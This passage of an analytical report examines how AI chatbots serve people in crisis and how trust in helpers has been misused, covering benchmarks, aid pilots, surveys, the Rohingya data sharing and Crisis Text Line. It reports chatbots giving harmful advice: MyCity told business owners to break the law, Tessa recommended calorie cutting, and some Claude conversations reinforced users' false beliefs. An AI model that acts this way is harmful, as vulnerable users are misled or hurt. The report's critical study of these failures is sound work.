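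In another respect, the scores are too lenient. If an official answer contains ten facts and a model gets only the deadline wrong, it scores 0.9, but the person who follows its answer may still lose her claim. The Open Data Institute reports that one model wrongly told a parent that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate always requires a court order, which could have cost the family money needlessly. Another told a pregnant woman that a maternity grant was available in Scotland, where it isn't.

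Shorter answers didn't reliably help. When the researchers gave the models three sample answers to imitate, six models made fewer claims, and five of those six scored lower. An operator who tells a chatbot to be brief should therefore retest it.

The Government Digital Service says that GOV.UK Chat answers questions about government better than widely used consumer assistants. That is plausible, because GOV.UK Chat draws only on official guidance, while the models in the Open Data Institute's benchmark answered without retrieving any documents. But the claim rests on the Government Digital Service's own tests. The benchmark's questions are public, so the government could test GOV.UK Chat on them and publish the result beside its own figure.

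### Signpost's pilots and the staff who check the drafts

Signpost's chatbot had a harder task, because its users might be looking for a shelter or fleeing a violent partner. The International Rescue Committee (IRC) tested it for six months in Greece, Italy, El Salvador and Kenya before releasing it to users. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that the pilot worked in 11 languages. Moderators and protection officers scored the chatbot's drafts, and Annan writes that the pass rate rose from 52% to 77%. Staff said they worked about 70% faster. The IRC gives similar figures.

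The scores of GOV.UK Chat (90%) and Signpost's chatbot (77%) do not show which is better, because the two tests used different measures. Signpost's staff judged whether a draft was safe, "client-centered" and "trauma-informed". In Signpost's quality framework, a client-centred answer uses simple language and addresses the person's most urgent need, and a trauma-informed one matches the person's tone and offers appropriate comfort. Signpost considered scoring accuracy separately but decided that its own measures covered some of the same ground. A kind, clear message that gave a shelter's old address could score well on them unless the moderator knew the shelter had moved.

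In their checks, staff found that the chatbot tended to give orders in an authoritative tone, a problem that an accuracy score would have missed. Signpost responded by adding a standard with a model sentence, in which contacting a named organisation "would be a good first step". An order to go there at once might contain the same address but would leave a frightened person less room to consider whether it was safe to go.

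Because the drafts failed so often, the pilot's safety depended on the moderators who checked them. If a moderator reviews 100 drafts, about 23 will be below standard. If she catches nine in ten of those, about two bad answers will reach users. If she is tired and catches only six in ten, about nine will. A moderator who used to write six answers an hour now gets through about ten, so she has six minutes for each instead of ten. That may make her lean more on the AI's draft, as people with little time did in the emergency medicine research.

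An operator could measure how well moderators catch mistakes by adding a few deliberately faulty drafts to their queue and counting how many they stop, as long as it intercepts the rest before they reach anyone. Without a figure like that, we don't know how many mistakes get through, even if a human checks every answer.

Signpost planned to assess by the end of May 2025 whether AI should answer users directly. Some of the IRC's agents have since answered users directly. The IRC says that it evaluates its agents rigorously, but its account gives no pass rate for these agents to compare with the 77%. This missing figure matters most because no moderator checks the agents' answers before users see them.

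Cisco's *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) describes SignpostChat, the newest stage of Signpost, which builds AI into the platform so that caseworkers can keep up with a growing number of inquiries. Cisco has funded Signpost since 2015, so it isn't a neutral observer. Caseworkers spend much of their time deciding which messages are urgent and who should handle them, and a language model could do some of this triage.

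In an experiment for the IRC, with Libya as the first case, engineers asked language models to flag high-risk messages, such as disclosures of violence or thoughts of self-harm. The models were right about 99% of the time. Small models that an organisation can run on its own computers did about as well as the large commercial ones, so messages about violence would not have to go to an outside supplier. Sorting messages into 18 types of service was harder, and the best models scored between 85% and 90% on a measure that combines precision and coverage, like the one in the citizen benchmark.

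The meaning of the engineers' 99% accuracy figure depends on how rare high-risk messages are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are high-risk. A program that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time, but it would miss everyone in danger. A model that classified 99% of each group correctly would catch 99 of the 100 high-risk messages and raise 99 false alarms among the others. Half of its alarms would be false, which is manageable if the team has enough staff to read them all. The number to publish is the share of high-risk messages missed, which can't be determined from overall accuracy alone.

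All the test messages were also synthetic, and software had translated them into Arabic and French. A real woman in danger may hint at it in dialect, or ask only about bus times because her husband reads her phone. The engineers gave testing on real messages the highest priority.

### An early asylum chatbot

An older prototype shows that a true answer can still mislead. Between October 2023 and January 2024, the Refugee Solidarity Network, a charity in New York, built a chatbot on asylum in Turkey, using more than 120 questions and answers that it and a Turkish partner had published. Cole's *Navigating Humanitarian AI* reports an informal test with the researchers' own questions, which gives little evidence of how often the chatbot would have failed with real users.

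A user asked the chatbot what to do if an asylum application is rejected. The chatbot correctly began with the right to appeal, but then explained the procedure for people in administrative detention, including a fifteen-day limit and a detention hotline number, although the user had not mentioned being detained. Each statement was correct, but a human expert would probably have explained which rules applied to whom. Checking each claim against the answer's sources would not have revealed this problem.

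The chatbot could also say when it lacked information. When asked how long the asylum process takes, it said it had no specific information and suggested an organisation that might. It did this less often in Somali and Sorani Kurdish, the languages in which it performed worst. Its replies in those languages were often ungrammatical, which Cole notes may have been partly due to poor translations of the source material. Today's models are much better, but the result is a reason to distrust any single score for a multilingual service. A pass rate of 77% could combine 85% for Spanish speakers with 50% for a smaller group who have fewer places to ask.

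### Two chatbots that gave harmful advice

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners with the city's rules. It ran on Microsoft's AI services and drew on the city's own business pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people to break the law. The chatbot said landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York.

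The rules were public, so the system probably failed because of how it found or used the text, and because it was released before anyone had checked its answers to such basic questions. From a management standpoint, the unchecked release seems more serious to me, since a lawyer could have found these mistakes in an afternoon.

The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down to save money.

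The warnings did little for the people most at risk. A landlord who wrongly refused a voucher might eventually have paid a fine, but the tenant lost the flat. She had never used the chatbot, so she had not seen its warning, and surveys of users would not have included her.

The other failure involved Tessa, a chatbot that researchers built to help prevent eating disorders, with replies written in advance. In a randomised trial with about 700 women, it reduced concerns about weight and shape. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, offered Tessa to the public. In the spring of 2023, the charity announced that it would close its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionise.

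In May 2023 the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa, an eating disorder charity's chatbot, had recommended losing one to two pounds a week and cutting up to 1,000 calories a day. Such advice can make an eating disorder worse. The charity took Tessa offline within a day or so, shortly before its helpline was due to close, which would leave users without either service.

According to NPR, the company that hosted Tessa had added generative AI to its software in 2022. The charity and the researchers said they had not known about or approved the change, while the company said its contract allowed it. The public was therefore using a different chatbot from the one the trial had tested, though both were called Tessa.

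Any operator that rents its technology from a supplier faces a version of this problem. GOV.UK Chat has moved from an OpenAI model to Anthropic's Claude, and its builders designed it to accept new models. Switching models has probably made it more accurate, but each change also makes earlier test results a little less relevant. An operator can protect itself by running a fixed set of difficult questions after every update and requiring the supplier to announce changes in advance.

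### People who never came back

Even a careful operator sees mainly the people who keep using the service. The figures of 73% and 64% for GOV.UK Chat in the app match a survey with 45 replies, from a pilot with 641 users. If 33 people found the chatbot useful and 12 didn't, the true share among all 641 could be anywhere between 5% and 98%, depending on what the other 596 thought. The real figure is surely far from both extremes. But the people who didn't reply may well differ from those who did, and surveying another 45 volunteers wouldn't solve that.

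Usage records are not enough to show whether a chatbot answered correctly. A tenant who gets the wrong answer about her notice period may leave satisfied and discover the mistake in court two months later. The records show one short conversation with no complaint, just as they would for a tenant who got the right answer and had no reason to return.

The pilots also missed many of the people who find public services hardest to use. The app pilot required an iPhone, and the released version requires a smartphone and a government login. People who lack either can still read the website, but the chatbot's results can't include their experience.

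The first GOV.UK Chat test also didn't compare the chatbot with ordinary search. When readers asked about this, the team replied that its existing measures weren't suitable. Without such a comparison, user satisfaction shows only that people found the chatbot acceptable. The comparison matters because the Behavioural Insights Team's trial found that people could do worse with a chatbot than with the right page alone.

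Smaller operators often have little data beyond a count of users. Sportellino, a non-profit chatbot that helps migrants in Italy with residence permits and health cards, had reached about 10,000 people by March 2026, according to Global Voices' *‘Sportellino’ is an AI chatbot who helps migrants navigate the maze* (2026). It asks for no registration or personal data, which protects people who have reason to fear the authorities but makes it hard for the operator to find out whether users got their permits.

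Advice offices and legal clinics could fill part of this gap without collecting anyone's chat history. They already meet people who missed a deadline or filled in the wrong form, and they could ask each new client where they got their information. Counting the answers would miss everyone who never sought help again, but it would include some people whom the chatbot's operator had recorded as satisfied.

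## What conversation records, surveys and interviews show

Staff at an advice office hear only from people who come in for help. Surveys and interviews can reach some of the others, and the companies behind the big chatbots can use software to analyze millions of conversations. The chat records show exactly what people typed, but not what they did next. Survey respondents can report what they did, though they may misremember it or describe themselves as more careful than they were.

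### Volunteers in Sudan

Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms are a network of more than 700 local groups whose volunteers bring food, medical help and shelter to people caught in the war that began in April 2023. In *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 89 of the volunteers and interviewed 15 about generative AI, mostly general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. The volunteers give help, so their answers aren't evidence of what recipients think, but they face the same danger, bad connections and shortage of doctors as the people they serve.

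Of the 89 respondents, 55% used generative AI in their work for the network, 34% didn't, and 11% weren't sure. All of them, including the non-users, said how far they agreed with statements about generative AI.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| It is useful in fast-paced work | 65% | 26% |
| Its information is usually accurate | 42% | 35% |
| It understands Sudanese words, places and context | 49% | 34% |
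| I usually need to check its output | 71% | 17% |
| In urgent situations it needs human review | 63% | 21% |
| Inaccurate output could harm the people we help | 51% | 29% |
| It may weaken trust between us and the people we help | 31% | 37% |

Fifty-eight people called the tools useful and 37 called them usually accurate, so at least 21 found them useful without agreeing that they were usually accurate. They could reasonably think so, because the most common uses were translation, data analysis and social media posts, and a volunteer who knows both languages can correct a translation.

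Relying on AI is harder to defend when nobody can check the answer. Ali and colleagues conclude that the war in Sudan makes AI most useful where its answers are hardest to verify. A volunteer who organises food in Khartoum gave them a hypothetical example: a girl sheltering from the fighting has a seizure, there is no doctor at hand, and the journey to one would put her life at risk. The volunteer said the quickest thing would be to ask a chatbot. By the logic of the reliance threshold, this can be reasonable even if the advice is often wrong, as long as wrong advice wouldn't make the seizure more dangerous. But the fighting also keeps away any doctor who could correct the advice.

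In one real case, a volunteer was inspecting solar panels at a dialysis centre with no tape measure and nobody to help him, and he didn't expect to return to the site. He used Gemini, with photographs and the position of the sun, to judge whether shadows would fall on the panels. He later raised this with the engineer, who had already allowed for shadows, so a mistake by Gemini would probably have led only to an unnecessary conversation.

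Volunteers also described questions that no chatbot could answer well. One said that a project budgeted at 600 dollars may cost a different amount within a week because prices and the exchange rate change so fast. Signpost's chatbot relies on retrieval, which helps only if somebody has already written down the new price. In a war, the people in the area often know the price first and may never write it down.

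### Why some volunteers didn't use it

Thirty respondents said they didn't use generative AI in this work. Eight of them didn't know how to, seven distrusted the output, and five had an unreliable internet connection. Interviewees gave reasons that multiple-choice questions tend to miss. One medical volunteer had worked on the front line, where armed men searched phones and could take a message or a search history as evidence of support for the other side. He hid his phone or left it at the hospital, because "having a phone was itself a crime". Another didn't need AI because a colleague in his group wrote all the reports. A third spent her days organising distributions face to face and had limited access to a smartphone, but would have liked to learn to use AI.

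All three count as non-users, but a training course would help only the last and might endanger the first. Similarly, some people in a war zone may not use an AI support service because they have correctly judged that opening the chat would put them at risk, so the operator shouldn't assume that non-users distrust the service or haven't heard of it.

Some users set their own limits on what they shared with AI. A volunteer who works with women at risk was willing to keep lists of names in online storage but would never give one to a chatbot, even to turn a handwritten list into a document. Another interviewee let AI write the outline of a report, then typed in the names and budgets himself. However, three others who stated similar limits then described work in which they seemed to upload names, figures or original records. The researchers couldn't tell whether the three had removed identifying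 details first. They had asked interviewees to share their screens and show how they worked, but all but one declined for security and privacy reasons.

The 71% who said they usually need to check AI output may not all do it. A volunteer with a report due and ten minutes of electricity left can send the draft unchecked even if they believe they should check it.

One interviewee argued that people should learn to do a task themselves before handing it to AI, because otherwise "instead of it being your assistant, you become its assistant". He was describing dependence through lost skill, which the month-long trials didn't test. We can't tell from one man's warning how many volunteers have lost a skill.

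These percentages can't be assumed to hold for the whole network of over 26,000 volunteers, because the survey spread through existing contacts and taking part mostly required a device, a connection and some safety. Even with a random sample of 89, the true share of AI users could be anywhere between about 45% and 65%. Still, that is far lower than in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's global survey of aid workers, which recruited mainly online and found that nearly everyone had used AI. The Sudan survey probably found so many more non-users partly because some volunteers with a connection carried the questionnaire to colleagues who had none.

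### A million and a half conversations with Claude

Surveys of this kind reach dozens of people, or at most a few thousand. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The researchers had access to the data because two of the four work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

The researchers looked for conversations that could leave a person worse at running her own life, which they call disempowerment potential. It has three forms. The chatbot may help distort her picture of reality, for example by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. It may make moral judgements for her, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Or it may take over her actions, for example by writing every message she sends to that partner. The researchers also looked for four conditions that might make such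 harm more likely: vulnerability, reliance, emotional attachment and treating the AI as an authority.

No person read the 1.5 million conversations. A small model first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then used written definitions to grade the rest on each form and each condition as none, mild, moderate or severe. Reliance counted as moderate if the user became distressed when the AI was unavailable and took many problems to it, and as severe if they couldn't get through the day without it. Finally, software grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, so that the researchers could see patterns while the messages stayed private.

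Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three forms, severe distortion of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability was more common, appearing in about one in 300. Severely vulnerable people typically had several crises at once, such as bereavement, debt and illness, and some described abuse or thoughts of suicide. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 with such users.

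The averages are low partly because so many people use Claude to write software. Software development made up about 40% of use, and under 1% of those conversations had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The share was about 5% for health and wellness and about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. Few people use an AI support service for programming, and most bring it problems with their health, families and homes. Its rate is therefore probably closer to these higher figures than to the average, although a service that only gives out lists of shelters may have a lower rate than average.

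### How vulnerable and reliant people used the chatbot

The summaries of severe reliance describe people who asked the chatbot what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. They worried about reaching message limits. Some dismissed therapy or family as unhelpful, even when the AI suggested them.

This report defines dependence by whether a person's other help has gone. In most of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the person still had some human support, and the AI filled the gaps. In about a quarter, human support was absent, estranged or rejected, and these people come closest to dependence. We can't tell whether the chatbot contributed to that loss of support or whether they turned to it because everyone else had already gone.

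Vulnerability was also far more common than reliance. Sharma and colleagues grouped 31,222 conversations with moderate or severe vulnerability and 3,850 with moderate or severe reliance. Even if every reliant conversation was also a vulnerable one, about seven in eight of these vulnerable conversations showed no moderate or severe reliance. As far as one can tell from single conversations, most people who bring a crisis to a chatbot seem to use it as one source of help among several.

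Conversations had disempowerment potential more often when the person was more vulnerable or reliant. This fits the concern that people in need are easier to mislead, but part of the link may come from the method. The same model graded vulnerability, reliance and disempowerment potential from the same transcript, and it may have given higher grades on everything when a conversation was long and desperate.

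A few conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. In 0.048%, the person seemed to have adopted a false belief with the AI's help, and in 0.018%, the person had acted on its words in a way that didn't fit their own values. Some people sent an ex-partner a message the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it. Most of those who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. In a separate analysis of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, people who had adopted a false belief rated their conversations more favorably than average.

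In the conversations that users rated, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Newer models may have behaved differently, or people may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Fewer users may also have rated ordinary failures as the models improved, which would make troubled conversations a larger share of those rated.

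### OpenAI's figures, converted to people

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It gave the same figure for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, such as attachment that comes at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

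ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month. Each share therefore comes to

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week.

We can't add the two groups, because some people will belong to both. The weekly number also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal intent every week, and over 62 million if they were different people each week. The actual total is somewhere in between. A fairly stable group would need lasting care, while people in a changing group would mostly need a good answer during a single crisis.

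The rate also depends on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI found signs of suicidal thoughts or intent in about 0.05% of messages, a third of the 0.15% it reported for users, even though it used a broader definition for messages. The share of users is more useful to an operator deciding how many staff should be ready to take over a conversation. At ChatGPT's rate, about 15 people a week would show signs of suicidal intent on a service with 10,000 weekly users. The number would probably be higher on a service for refugees or people who have lost their homes.

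These numbers don't show that ChatGPT made anybody suicidal or lonely. Many of these people would have been in distress anyway, and some may have told the chatbot because they had nobody else to tell. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are so rare that a small change in how it detects them could change the numbers a lot. Outsiders can't repeat the count, because only OpenAI has the conversations. Sharma and colleagues have at least published their grading instructions, so another company could apply them to its own users' conversations.

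### What a classifier cannot see

A classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, and here it uses only the text of one conversation. If the volunteer in Khartoum had really asked a chatbot about the girl's seizure, the record would contain a medical question, an answer and perhaps a thank-you. A classifier might correctly grade the vulnerability as severe, but the text wouldn't show whether the volunteer followed the advice, whether the girl recovered, or whether there was a doctor two streets away whom he didn't know about.

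Sharma and colleagues regard their count of actual harm as a lower bound because people may not report harm in the chat. A woman who loses a friend over a message Claude wrote for her, for example, may never go back to complain. Looking at each conversation separately can also make dependence hard to see. If she asks about her landlord on Monday, her medication on Tuesday and her sister on Wednesday, each conversation may look like ordinary use, and only together would they show that she now takes everything to the chatbot.

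The grading also has errors. In a test against human graders, over 95% of the model's grades were within one level of the human's, but this counted a "severe" as agreement where a person would have said "moderate". Small error rates can also distort the counts for rare categories. One in 300 of 1.5 million conversations is 5,000, and if the model wrongly graded one in 1,000 of the others as severe, that would add about 1,500 false cases. The model also missed cases, because the cheap model used for the first screening discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations that should have gone forward. The researchers present their results as a broad picture, not as precise estimates.

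These records also leave out people who don't go online. A chapter of IFRC's *World Disasters Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that 2.6 billion people are offline, disproportionately women, older people and people in the poorest countries. If an agency moves its help into a chat, that estimate is a rough guide to who will be missing from its data, and even a good classifier can't detect their distress from the transcripts.

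### What people affected by crises say about aid chatbots

Very little published research asks aid recipients directly what they think of these services. The most cited early study, IFRC's *Chatbots in Humanitarian Contexts* (2023), reports interviews with 11 practitioners and a short survey with five replies. It describes what users wanted only as staff remembered it. The Engine Room, a non-profit that advises civil society on technology, carried out the research between October 2022 and February 2023, when most aid chatbots still followed a script.

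Several practitioners said that people expected to reach somebody who could handle complicated questions and reply personally, especially in an emergency. Many users typed statements instead of questions. A scripted bot that responds only to keywords can't process a message like "my house is gone", and people got stuck in loops of error messages. Some staff ended up with double the work, because they had to read the transcripts to check whether people had got what they needed, and then follow up.

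Language models have solved part of this. They can handle typing errors and slang and respond sensibly to a statement. But a person who wants someone who can deal with her case may want a decision, a bed or a signature, which a better conversation doesn't supply. Some GOV.UK Chat users wanted much the same thing three years later. Dialects also remain a problem. Staff on a United Nations-led telecommunications project had found that they couldn't simply reuse an Arabic chatbot where people spoke another dialect. In the Sudan survey, 49% still said that AI output was worse in Arabic or local dialects than in English.

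The practitioners advised that chatbots should add to human contact and never replace it, and that users should always know when they are talking to a bot and how to reach a person. In *Chatbots in humanitarian contexts*, which announced the study, Johnson, Paes and Guzman urge organisations to proceed with caution. The study had 16 respondents, too few to show how common any of these problems were, but it is still useful because people who had run such services volunteered what went wrong.

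For IFRC's World Disasters Report, volunteers and staff from ten national societies interviewed 132 volunteers and community members affected by crises. The interviews covered harmful information in general, so they don't show how many of these people would accept advice from a chatbot. The report goes beyond this evidence when it warns that people in a crisis may credit a humanlike AI with intentions and credibility, become dependent on it, and lose trust in real human contact. The trials of friendly chatbots make it plausible that people would become attached, but the loss of trust in human helpers is still a prediction.

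The report describes WikiRumours, a service that the Sentinel Project, a non-profit, ran in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. People sent in rumours by text message or phone call, and trained moderators checked them and replied within 24 hours. At first the project relied on local people it had trained as community ambassadors, but this wasn't enough, because residents trusted chiefs and religious leaders more. The team then brought those leaders into the checking. If that pattern holds for chatbots, an operator may gain more trust by having a respected local person vouch for the answers than by making the chatbot sound kinder, though that trust would not show that the answers are reliable.

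Communities often place a lot of trust in aid organisations. The IFRC Solferino Academy reports an average score of 8.15 out of 10 across seven countries on an index of communities' trust in their Red Cross or Red Crescent society. Transparency scored lowest, at 6.34. The index doesn't cover AI. But if people who trust the emblem also trust a chatbot that carries it, as some GOV.UK users trusted a chatbot because it was on a government website, they would do so despite rating the organisation lowest on transparency.

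Attempts to bring refugees into decisions about AI are recent. In December 2024 the CDAC Network, an alliance that promotes communication with communities in disasters, and FilmAid Kenya consulted refugees in Kenya's Kakuma camp and the nearby Kalobeyei settlement. The network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* describes this as the first documented effort to involve refugee communities in the design and governance of AI, and says that it exposed power imbalances that undermined real participation. The network's director says in *Why community engagement is the smart strategy for AI in humanitarian response* that the voices of people affected by crises are "barely present" where others make the decisions. CDAC exists to promote such consultation, so this view is to be expected from its director, but the scarcity of surveys supports it.

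### Why people rely on what they distrust

National surveys have asked far more people about AI, though seldom people in crisis. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), by Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, reports an online survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the respondents, 66% used AI with some regularity, but only 46% were willing to trust it. As in Sudan, use and trust did not always go together, since at least 20% of respondents must have been using AI regularly without being willing to trust it.

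In the United States, AI use has grown despite distrust. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share had been about the same in 2023, but over roughly the same period the share of adults who had ever used ChatGPT doubled to about a third.

This is partly because trusting AI in general is different from trusting a tool with a particular task. A person who is asked whether she trusts AI may think of faked videos, job losses or the companies behind it. When she pastes in a letter from the housing office, she is deciding whether the tool can explain that letter. The British survey mentioned earlier asked about trust in language models for information on particular subjects, and most people trusted them at least somewhat.

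People also choose what to use AI for. A man who would never ask a chatbot about his asylum appeal may use it every day to translate messages from his son's school. He uses AI heavily, trusts it little and judges quite well when to use it. But people often stop exercising such judgement under pressure. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Distrusting AI in general doesn't stop people from overtrusting a particular answer, especially a clear, polite one that saves them time.

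People in need can also use AI services heavily without trusting them, because their alternatives are poor. National surveys barely capture this, because they mostly reach people who can wait for an office to open or pay someone to read a contract. In many countries, people with precarious lives are also the least likely to be included in online surveys. The volunteer in Khartoum would ask a chatbot about a seizure because there might be nobody else to ask, and didn't claim that it would be right.

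## Cases in which trust in a helper served other ends

Chat records and surveys show how people use a helper, but they rarely show what the operator does with the information people share. Most of what is known about that comes from journalists, human rights researchers and, in two cases, the operators themselves. Some of the best documented cases involve no chatbot, but the people in them were in the same position as someone who uses an AI support service, because they needed help and couldn't see where their words or fingerprints went.

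### The Rohingya registration

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people from Rakhine State in Myanmar. Myanmar denies them citizenship, and more than 700,000 of them fled a military crackdown there to Bangladesh in 2017. In June 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering the refugees, taking fingerprints, iris scans, photographs and details of each family. The government then gave everyone over 12 a "Smart Card", which people needed to get food, health care and other help.

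Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) reports that Bangladesh also used the data to help Myanmar decide which refugees to take back. By early 2021, Bangladesh had sent Myanmar lists with at least 830,000 names. UNHCR said it hadn't drawn up these lists, but acknowledged that the personal details in those sent from 2019 onwards, including thumbprints, came from the joint registration.

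Human Rights Watch interviewed 24 refugees, and 23 said they had thought the registration was only for the card and a headcount. One of these men learned otherwise back at his tent, when he read his printed receipt and saw a "yes" in the box for sharing his data with Myanmar. He said nobody had asked him. The receipt was in English, which only three of the 24 could read.

The 24th man did remember being asked. He agreed because he needed the card and thought he wouldn't get it if he refused. His alternative was a refugee camp without rations, so he would have agreed to almost anything. Even if the officer would have given him the card anyway, that didn't help him, because he didn't know it.

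Twenty-one of the refugees later learned that Myanmar had cleared them for return, and all of them went into hiding in other camps. One man was also on a Myanmar government list of suspected members of an armed group, and he feared that his clearance was a trap to get him back and arrest him.

UNHCR denied any wrongdoing. Its *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021) says staff asked separately about sharing data with Myanmar, confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and explained that people who refused would get the same help. The refugees told Human Rights Watch that they had signed nothing and that an officer had typed their answers into a computer.

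These accounts conflict about the people interviewed, but both could be partly true of a registration that covered hundreds of thousands of people. Some officers may have asked the question carefully while others ticked the box to keep the queue moving. UNHCR could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how many families refused and still received a card. It told Human Rights Watch that the vast majority agreed, but didn't say how many refused.

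UNHCR's public statements at the time also make it less likely that everyone understood. In September 2018, one of its registration officers said on a Rohingya radio show that the card was not associated with repatriation. The officer mentioned that Bangladesh would share limited information with Myanmar, but not that Myanmar would use it to assess who could return.

The Bangladeshi government gained most directly. It had agreed with Myanmar to vet refugees for return, and its own first registration lacked the detail needed to do so. UNHCR argues that the refugees gained too, because a record of where they used to live supports their right to go home. This argument is serious because most Rohingya have no papers to prove where they come from. But the same record gives the government they fled a list of who they are, and most of those interviewed had no chance to weigh that risk.

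In 2021 UNHCR said it had monitored the effects of the data sharing and found no harm so far. Bangladesh hadn't forced anyone in the camps to return by then. The Straits Times' *Myanmar confirms nearly 309,000 Rohingya in Bangladesh, says security issues delaying repatriation* (2026) reports Myanmar's statement that the 2018 and 2019 arrangements led to no returns.

Myanmar is still checking the names, however. ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026) reports that Myanmar had checked 426,545 of 828,824 by the end of July 2026. It accepted 308,797 people as former residents of Rakhine, up from about 42,000 in early 2021. It couldn't verify 113,507 and said that 4,241 had taken part in terrorist activities. Some of these entries may come from the earliest lists, which didn't use UNHCR's data. Still, the accusations make the man's fear of a trap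 easier to understand, and they show how long people may have to wait to learn how registering will affect them.

### Families who refused

In a later dispute, in 2025, 300 to 400 Rohingya refugee families, many of whom had lived in Bangladesh since the early 1990s, refused to give fingerprints and iris scans. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that they lost their food rations and cooking fuel after they refused. In a letter that March, UNHCR had confirmed that it could give no humanitarian assistance to people without biometric registration.

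UNHCR said biometrics prevent fraud and help keep donors' confidence when money is short. It also said the families still had access to health care and education, but a refugee representative said clinics had turned people away.

In Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugees off food aid list*, UNHCR adds that the families can still register at any time and that it doesn't share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar. The second claim may be literally true, but it offers the families little protection, because Bangladesh, not UNHCR, sent the data in the earlier case.

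More Bangladeshi authorities are getting access to the refugees' records. UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* lists the foreign ministry, the passport department, the election commission and the telecommunications regulator among them. The rollout was due in 2026, according to UNHCR's *Privacy Notice*. Refugees should get some benefits, such as the right to buy a SIM card legally, and Bangladesh has assured UNHCR that it won't pass the data to Myanmar. But refugees who refuse to have their data processed may lose their registration, and with it their assistance.

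The wider use of the database has also affected Bangladeshi citizens. The government has connected it to the national identity card server, which automatically compares fingerprints. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* reports that the database includes at least 420 of the roughly 500 Bengali families living in two camp areas. The authorities have received about 1,000 applications to remove names. Some of these people may not have been entitled to the relief they registered for, but someone who gives fingerprints for a food parcel would hardly expect to have trouble getting a passport years later.

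### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. It describes its service as confidential, so people who wrote to it probably assumed that only a counsellor, and perhaps a supervisor, would read their messages. But the charity also shared data from these conversations with a company called Loris.ai, after removing identifying details.

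In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, founding board member danah boyd (2022) describes how the charity extended its use of stored conversations beyond their original purpose in several steps. By her account, it first stored them because counsellors had to be able to hand conversations over to each other. It then used them to train new counsellors and, when too few were free, to work out which texters were in the most danger. Later it gave selected researchers access to scrubbed data. Its agreement with Loris followed the pattern of its agreements with researchers.

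Each use had a reason connected with helping people, so the next one seemed a small step. But the board turned down groups that wanted to buy the data outright, and boyd blocked a suggestion to automate some of the counselling. The board accepted Loris because the company promised to teach the counsellors' skills to people at work, which boyd hoped would reduce the need for a crisis line. Other board members also saw a possible source of income, since the charity held a significant share in the company.

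By 2021, words that people had written in despair had become useful to companies that handle complaints. BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* quotes Loris's claim that the AI chat software it was selling helped customer service staff understand a customer's sentiment and write effective replies.

The terms of service allowed the sharing, and texters received a link to them at first contact. But boyd knew that "no one would read it" and thought the board had to decide for itself what was ethical. This approach was more honest than pointing to the small print, but it also made the board the judge of a deal in which its own organisation had a financial interest.

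The arrangement drew wide attention in January 2022, when Politico reported on it. Crisis Text Line first responded that the story had "cherry-picked and omitted information", as quoted in Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*. Brendan Carr (2022), a member of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected in a letter to both organisations. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, had earlier supported the charity's work on sharing scrubbed data with academics. But EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use was unethical however well the data was scrubbed.

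Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement on 31 January, within days of the report. Its statement, *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, says that the organization asked Loris to delete the data and added a plain summary to its terms, and that Loris hadn't accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. boyd writes that she wouldn't vote for the company again, knowing what she knows now.

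No one is known to have identified a texter through Loris, and the contracts were meant to prevent it, but EPIC's objection doesn't depend on a leak. Baier distinguishes trust from reliance. Under that distinction, texters could rely on the charity to hide their names and still feel betrayed by how it used their words. A woman might be glad that the messages she sent in a crisis helped to train counsellors, but appalled that they also helped a shop to calm its customers.

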